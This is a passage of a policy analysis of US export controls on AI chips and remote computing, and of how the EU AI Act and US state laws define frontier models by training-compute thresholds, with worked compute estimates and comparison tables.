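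In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for the most powerful chips worldwide. BIS moved the existing headquarters requirement for those chips into the same paragraph as the new worldwide one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether the headquarters requirement still applied, since it was now in a paragraph that BIS was mostly not enforcing. This doubt did not affect the weaker chips in part b of entry 3A090, because BIS had left their headquarters requirement where it was.

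BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that exporters still needed the licence. BIS reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had not suspended the requirement.

### A clarification or a closed gap?

A BIS spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Good evidence supports this. The government never repealed the requirement. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a law firm's summary of the May 2025 announcement, already listed it among the controls that BIS had not announced plans to change. Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had previously informed it of the requirement by letter.

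Critics said a gap had been open for a year. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it "a HUGE problem", according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). He said BIS's decision not to enforce certain controls had let Chinese firms buy chips through units in other countries.

CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing "an ambiguity", which is probably the fairest account. The officials were right about the law, but exporters classify their own transactions, and for a year BIS left them unsure whether it would enforce this requirement. By the perfect-enforcement test, any unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries were an enforcement failure that BIS's own announcement helped cause.

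Nobody has published a count of those sales. The report that Chinese firms may have acquired hundreds of thousands of chips abroad comes from one unnamed person in the supply chain who spoke to Reuters. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* and Tolomia both credit Reuters. Tom's Hardware credits the South China Morning Post, but it also describes a single source, which suggests that the claim is the same. An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington warned in general terms that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

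Trade figures offer only weak support. Tom's Hardware cites a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but US cloud companies build data centres there too. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began, but a billing address does not show where the chips went or who used them. Nvidia's letter also makes very large direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries less likely, at least after it arrived, though other companies sell servers that contain Nvidia's chips.

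BIS did not try to recover chips that had already been delivered. Genuine data centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations may keep using, storing and servicing them "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets this as including data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. A Chinese subsidiary that bought chips during that year could therefore keep the computing power. The guidance refers sellers to the procedure for disclosing their own violations and does not pardon them.

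McGuire also said the guidance left open a problem with chips that Chinese companies design themselves and pay factories abroad to make. Factories such as Taiwan's TSMC, he said, no longer had to take extra care that the customer was not a Chinese shell company. BIS tightened those checks in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. The new rule removes two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or many other listed countries. Such a designer now generally needs approval or authorisation.

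### The affiliates rule and its 50 per cent test

The headquarters test applies to every Chinese company but only to advanced chips. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties, and exporters need a licence to send them a much wider range of goods. A listed company's subsidiary used to escape these restrictions if it was legally separate and not itself listed. In September 2025 BIS issued the *Affiliates Rule*, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. It does the same for some other lists, including one of military users.

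National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how to count ownership. Exporters must add together the stakes of different listed parties, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough to trigger the rule. They must also follow ownership down the chain. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, the rule covers both firms, even though the listed company's economic share of B is only 25 per cent. Because the rule counts ownership and not control, it does not automatically cover a firm in which the listed company owns 49 per cent and appoints the whole board.

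The table compares three tests for buyers outside China, using invented companies.

| Buyer | Address in China | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Affiliates rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary wholly owned by an unlisted Shanghai firm | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Singapore firm in which two listed Chinese companies hold 30% and 20% | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
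| Singapore firm in which a listed Chinese company holds 49% and appoints the board | Not covered | Depends on what "ultimate parent" means | Not covered |
| Singapore firm whose founders moved its headquarters from Beijing, with no listed owners | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The May guidance does not define "ultimate parent", so the third row is uncertain. The fourth row may describe a harmless company that has left China for good or a Chinese company that has only changed its address. None of the tests in the table distinguishes between the two.

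The affiliates rule also leaves out companies in the United States, even those wholly owned by listed parties. Two senators have introduced a bill that would have BIS review whether such companies can obtain products that their foreign parents cannot, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

Defining coverage by ownership makes it harder to check whether a buyer is covered. Exporters could previously check a buyer's name against a government list, but no list will name every company that the affiliates rule covers. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

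The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the text has not changed, so the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is outside the Entity List restrictions, as it was before September 2025, and how long that lasts depends largely on trade negotiations between the two governments.

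### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

A company can rent time on AI chips that stay in someone else's data centre. It sends its programs and data over the internet and receives the results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. BIS had long advised that this service was outside the export regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

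The advice made sense when customers mainly rented computers to run websites and payrolls. With AI chips, the export rule is meant to prevent harm that comes from the calculations, and a renter gets those just as an owner does. Owning still has some advantages, since a provider can cut off a renter and may notice what the renter is doing.

The Shanghai start-up INF Tech obtained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. If the reporting is accurate, the operator in effect bought the chips for a company that could not have imported them, yet each step could be lawful under BIS's advice.

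Even then, some controls applied to rented computing. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The catch-all control on those uses did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The law behind the export regulations authorises BIS to control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods. The bill would add remote access to this list, so that BIS could require licences for it and penalise violations. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and uses to cover, so the bill would not itself ban any rental.

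The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

One industry objection is the cost of checking customers. Crowell & Moring expect the bill to disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies built on the assumption that renting is not exporting. JPMorgan said in its report that applying the bill could require Asian cloud providers to verify their customers and obtain licences. Nvidia reportedly warned its customers that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. A chip seller can investigate a buyer once, before delivery, but a cloud provider's customers keep changing, and some resell what they rent.

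Cloud providers also fear losing business to Chinese rivals. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, made that argument against the Diffusion Rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), and it applies to this bill too. These companies earn money from the rentals, which is a reason to discount their warnings somewhat. The argument about rivals also holds only if China has enough good chips to serve foreign customers, and CNAS's low estimate of Chinese production for 2026 makes that doubtful for now. The difficulty of checking customers is a stronger objection, because it would remain even without rivals.

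### The November 2026 rule on data centres

In mid-November, without waiting for the Senate to act, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements". It credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

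The rule restricts rentals mostly by controlling the hardware they need. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved, including those in separate data centres that share work as a single system. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. INF Tech's reported 32 racks, at 2,592,000 TPP each, total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit.

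The limit of 12 million TPP still allows a fair amount of training. It equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 per cent of that speed, a company could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier.

Exporters must obtain the data centre's customer checks, including information on who owns or controls those customers, partly so that Chinese companies cannot escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

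For chips already abroad, BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves or sells the chip. The data centre operator then needs a licence. Centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. Its authority looks firmest over new shipments, because sending a chip abroad is clearly an export, and much less certain when a foreign operator rents an already installed chip to a different customer.

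BIS also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence in some of these cases, because it covered chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads "for" as including chips in a data centre where such a company rents more than half the computing power. National Law Review mocks the idea that the restriction had existed all along. The criticism is fair, because BIS is relying on a broad reading of one word after years of advising that computing services were not subject to the regulations. In May 2026, by contrast, it could point to a text that plainly named foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia has nevertheless told customers that it will not sell to those who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live.

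The half-share test and the 12 million TPP limit catch different arrangements. A data centre that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies provides them with about 63 million TPP, far above the limit, but they rent only 40 per cent of its chips, so the half-share test doesn't catch it. That test does catch a data centre that rents 700 of its 1,000 H100s to a single Chinese company, even though the 11 million or so TPP it provides is just under the limit. The limit is a better proxy for the ability to train a large model, which depends on how many chips a company can use and hardly at all on its share of the data centre.

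Some rented computing remains outside the rule. A chip in a data centre in Virginia has not left the country, so the rule does not apply when a Chinese company rents it. This may be deliberate, since US officials can inspect a data centre at home far more easily than one abroad, but the renter gets the same computing power. The rule also exempts *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Katten points out that BIS's explanation of the rule contradicts this exemption, because it says that data centres serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

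BIS also changed how it defines the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A B200 chip bound for a Malaysian company therefore needs a licence, whoever will use it. This rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on the data centre's customers, but it also burdens Malaysian companies that have no connection with China.

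### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is different because the export rule already covers it. The best-known estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count undetected shipments, so they relied on indirect evidence such as press reports and allowed for the cases that such reports miss. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling went beyond a few small shipments, but the upper end of its range is well over ten times the lower end, which is too wide to show whether enforcement improved from one year to the next.

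Criminal cases give firmer numbers, but for a much smaller part of the trade. In October 2025 the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or 4 per cent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. H200 exports to China still need a licence under the January 2026 policy.

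Better inspection and investigation could reduce this trade without any change in the definition. The senators who proposed the review of US affiliates also want to extend the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten. They say smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute.

The definition still affects how much smuggling there is. When Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, they had less reason to pay a smuggler. The November rule makes large rentals harder, so some of that demand may return to smuggling. The rule has not been in force long enough to measure the effect.

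## How laws define a frontier AI model by training compute

Chip controls restrict hardware, regardless of what a company trains on it. Other laws define the AI model itself and place duties on its developer, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers want these duties to fall on *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. They cannot list these models because most do not exist yet when a legislature votes. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have therefore used training compute as a proxy for capability.

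### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the use of training compute. They start from *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's error falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people depend on it. Each step in this argument is less certain than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute an "even cruder proxy" for risks than for capabilities.

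Lawmakers prefer to define frontier models by training compute for practical reasons. Capability tests would measure a model's danger better, but nobody can test a model before it exists or know how many users it will have before its release. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to book the chips in advance. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out small firms. The California legislature wrote into its law that it aimed to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

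A developer that trains with less compute to stay under a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, much as a chip designer who cuts TPP gets a chip that is worse at training. Some techniques weaken this link between compute and capability, but the link still makes a training-compute threshold harder to evade than the 2022 limit on a chip's transfer rate.

Heim and Koessler conclude that officials should use a compute threshold to select which models to examine, and that the safeguards for each model should depend on closer study of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern when he vetoed the bill SB 1047 in September 2024, questioning whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". A year later he signed SB 53, which sets the same compute threshold but mostly requires developers to disclose information.

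### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard formula for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (here, the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight that training takes for each token. About two are for processing the token, as in inference, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights.

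Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 38 per cent of the 10²⁶ in the US laws.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, as in the earlier 10²⁶ example, and adjust for the share of the rated speed that the chips achieved. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. At 40 per cent of the H100's rated 989 trillion operations per second, this comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 per cent more than the first estimate. Both methods put the model between the two thresholds.

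The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ and stay below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate it grows by 30 per cent in about ten weeks.

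The formula can give misleading results when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Commission offers it only for *dense* models, which use them all. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

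### The legal texts compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about their largest models, including how they protected the weights and what safety testing had found. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was to apply until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

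The EU AI Act instead uses training compute to presume capability. It places extra duties on models with *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and may try to show that the model lacks these capabilities. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's parameters, data, benchmark results and number of users.

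California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have covered efficient models below the threshold, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results to know whether the law applied.

The three state laws that followed share almost the same definition, so any flaw in it affects all three. It appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

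| Text | Threshold (operations) | Cost or revenue test | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Commerce Secretary | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | None | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
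| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly official advice from 2029 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

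| Text | What counts as training | Models that someone modifies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Computing power used to train the model, with no mention of fine-tuning | No separate rule |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Nearly all compute that improves the model, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | The modifier becomes responsible after using more than a third of the original compute |
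| California SB 1047 | Computing power used to train the model, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Covered if fine-tuning a covered model took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | No separate threshold |

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers of older models, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In Illinois, many of the duties do not start until 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

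The state laws may not survive in their current form. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his policy framework calls for federal law to override them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as likely targets.

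The laws also differ in what triggers their duties. In the three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. The EU duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. According to the European Commission, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

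### A second, lower threshold in Europe

The AI Act places lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, on all general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for these models, so the Commission chose one. The Commission's consultation paper suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final guidelines use 10²³ and apply it to models that generate language, or that make images or video from text. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10²³ had been research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

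The new threshold is meant to correspond to a recital in the Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters, but the two measures give different results for some of the Commission's own examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

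Whether a model is general-purpose under the EU AI Act also depends on what it can do. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if their model falls into the *systemic risk* category, which the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold identifies.

### Cost and revenue tests

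SB 1047's cost test would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. At 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost $140 million, and the bill would have covered the model. At less than about $1.42 an hour, the same run would have cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold, so an equally capable model would not have been covered.

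The three enacted state laws instead use revenue to define a *large frontier developer* as one that, combined with its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner), had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the United States.

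Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and had $50 million in revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties, however dangerous its model was. The revenue test measures whether a company can afford to comply, but a company can spend heavily on training before it earns much.

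New York originally planned to cover such companies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state replaced this test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the law but made it easier for companies to follow both states' laws.

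The original New York text also covered some models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if it imitated a frontier model and its compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition drops this rule.

### What counts towards the total

Modern training has many stages, so a developer needs to know which ones count toward a compute threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

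The table shows how these rules apply to a hypothetical developer. *Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model has generated. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which the model tries tasks and receives a score.

| Activity | FLOP | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, of which the developer keeps a tenth | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts in full | Not mentioned |
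| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments that taught the staff something | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the older model that the new one imitates | 20 × 10²⁴ | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The EU total is (8.0 + 1.5 + 0.9) × 10²⁴ = 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the synthetic data it kept, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁴, just below it. The Commission rules this out because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones. However, compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, so the same model could fall below the threshold if its data were public.

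Compute from an abandoned training run counts toward a new model's total if the developer starts the new run from the abandoned run's weights, but not if the developer carries over only what its staff learned.

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the merged models. Merging two independent models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each therefore produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold, even though the merging itself takes hardly any compute and may not make the result much more capable. If both models are fine-tuned versions of one original, counting the original run once would make sense, but the Commission's annex on counting does not address this.

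When a developer fine-tunes its own model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the developer to add the compute used to the model's training total. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting fine-tuning. They said that scaling laws describe the main training run, that repeatedly measuring fine-tuning is impractical, and that it usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, or 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. The last point is out of date, because in July 2025 xAI presented its Grok 4 model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main run. A rule that ignored later training could miss about half the compute behind such a model. Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth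 5 to 20 times more training compute, which suggests that even a full count of compute understates the effect of those improvements.

None of these laws counts inference, the compute a model uses to answer requests after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the AI Act's threshold does not cover it and that the revoked executive order did not either.

### When another company modifies the model

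Many companies fine-tune models that someone else trained. Making each of them responsible for the whole model would be harsh, but exempting them all would leave large changes unregulated. The European Commission therefore normally treats anyone who modifies a model as the *provider* of the modified version, with the legal duties that brings, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

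The Commission set a share instead of a fixed amount because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of data. The next table applies the rule to Llama 3.1 405B and a hypothetical smaller model.

| Original compute | Modifier adds | Share of original | Combined total | Does the modifier take on the systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 32% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
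| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 34% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | 22% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | 44% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Probably |

The modifier in the first row uses more compute than the Act's threshold for a whole new model, yet the one-third rule does not make it a provider. In the third row, training the finished model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither company has the systemic-risk duties under the guidelines, because the original developer stayed below the threshold and the modifier stayed below the one-third limit. The fourth row is marked "probably" because the result depends on adding the two amounts of compute together, which the annex implies for models built on existing weights.

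The one-third rule measures how much compute a modification takes, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. A modifier can remove a model's safeguards with very little fine-tuning. The rule's gaps may not matter much in practice, because it is only a guide to the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

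If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be almost four times stricter than the ordinary rule, so a modifier has a good reason to find out the true number.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. For the US executive order, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent. They based this limit on evidence that fine-tuning improved a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent of the original compute.

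California and New York set a much higher bar. Their definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. This most naturally means that a modifier's own compute must exceed 10²⁶, so none of the modifiers in the table would come close to qualifying. Illinois uses shorter wording that probably means the same thing.

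### The abandoned export control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also brought training compute into export control, by adding entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covered the weights of *closed* models (those whose weights are kept private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States and 18 partner countries or territories could use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies produced with controlled US chips. Perkins Coie estimated that 10²⁶ was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

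The entry excluded *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Even with perfect enforcement, a company could therefore have published a model worldwide without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same model privately to a foreign customer.

The drafters clearly saw that open models weakened the case for controlling closed ones, because they also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If someone had released an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less compute would no longer have been controlled. This threshold resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers, except that it would have risen automatically as open models improved. But exporters would have had to estimate how much compute it takes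 to match a rival's model, which is much harder than adding up the compute they used to train their own.

A separate rule dealt with closed models built on open ones. Without it, a developer could have downloaded an open model, trained it much further in private and claimed the exclusion. Perkins Coie says the entry covered such a model if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

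Suppose a company starts with an open model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it adds 5 × 10²⁵, the addition is 20 per cent of the 2.5 × 10²⁶ total, so the entry does not cover the new model. If it adds 7 × 10²⁵, the addition is about 26 per cent of the total, and the entry covers it. These calculations assume that "total" includes the additional training. On that reading, the US threshold of a quarter of the total is the same as the EU threshold of a third of the original, although the US rule decided whether weights needed an export licence and the EU rule decides who is responsible for a model.

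The Trump administration abandoned the rule the week exporters were due to start complying with most of it, so nobody learned whether officials could enforce a licence requirement for files so easy to copy.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A model can now pass that threshold without being near the frontier, and its developer could cite this to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

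The US threshold still covers far fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only "a handful" exceed 10²⁶, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Reaching 30 that soon would require a very fast rise, unless the projection includes models whose developers have not confirmed their compute. Nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that also meet the $500 million revenue test.

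Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models because developers do not publish it. Meta released enough information to calculate Llama 3.1's compute in two ways. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its 2023 technical report on the model. Researchers can estimate compute from a company's chips or a model's performance, but these estimates are least useful near a threshold, where a small error can change whether the law covers the model.

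The EU requires developers to report the training compute of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission, to two significant figures, but does not require them to publish it. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The three state laws require developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not include training compute.

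As with export controls, the developer therefore decides first whether the law applies to it. The Illinois audits will not solve this problem, because a company will hire an auditor only if it accepts that it is a large frontier developer. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

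## Capable models below a training-compute threshold

A compute threshold could miss dangerous models even if every developer reported its training compute honestly, because the laws count only the operations used in training. Developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer counted operations by using particular techniques, or simply because methods improve every year. Some models below a threshold may therefore be as capable, and as dangerous, as models above it. Better enforcement would not help, because the definition excludes these models.

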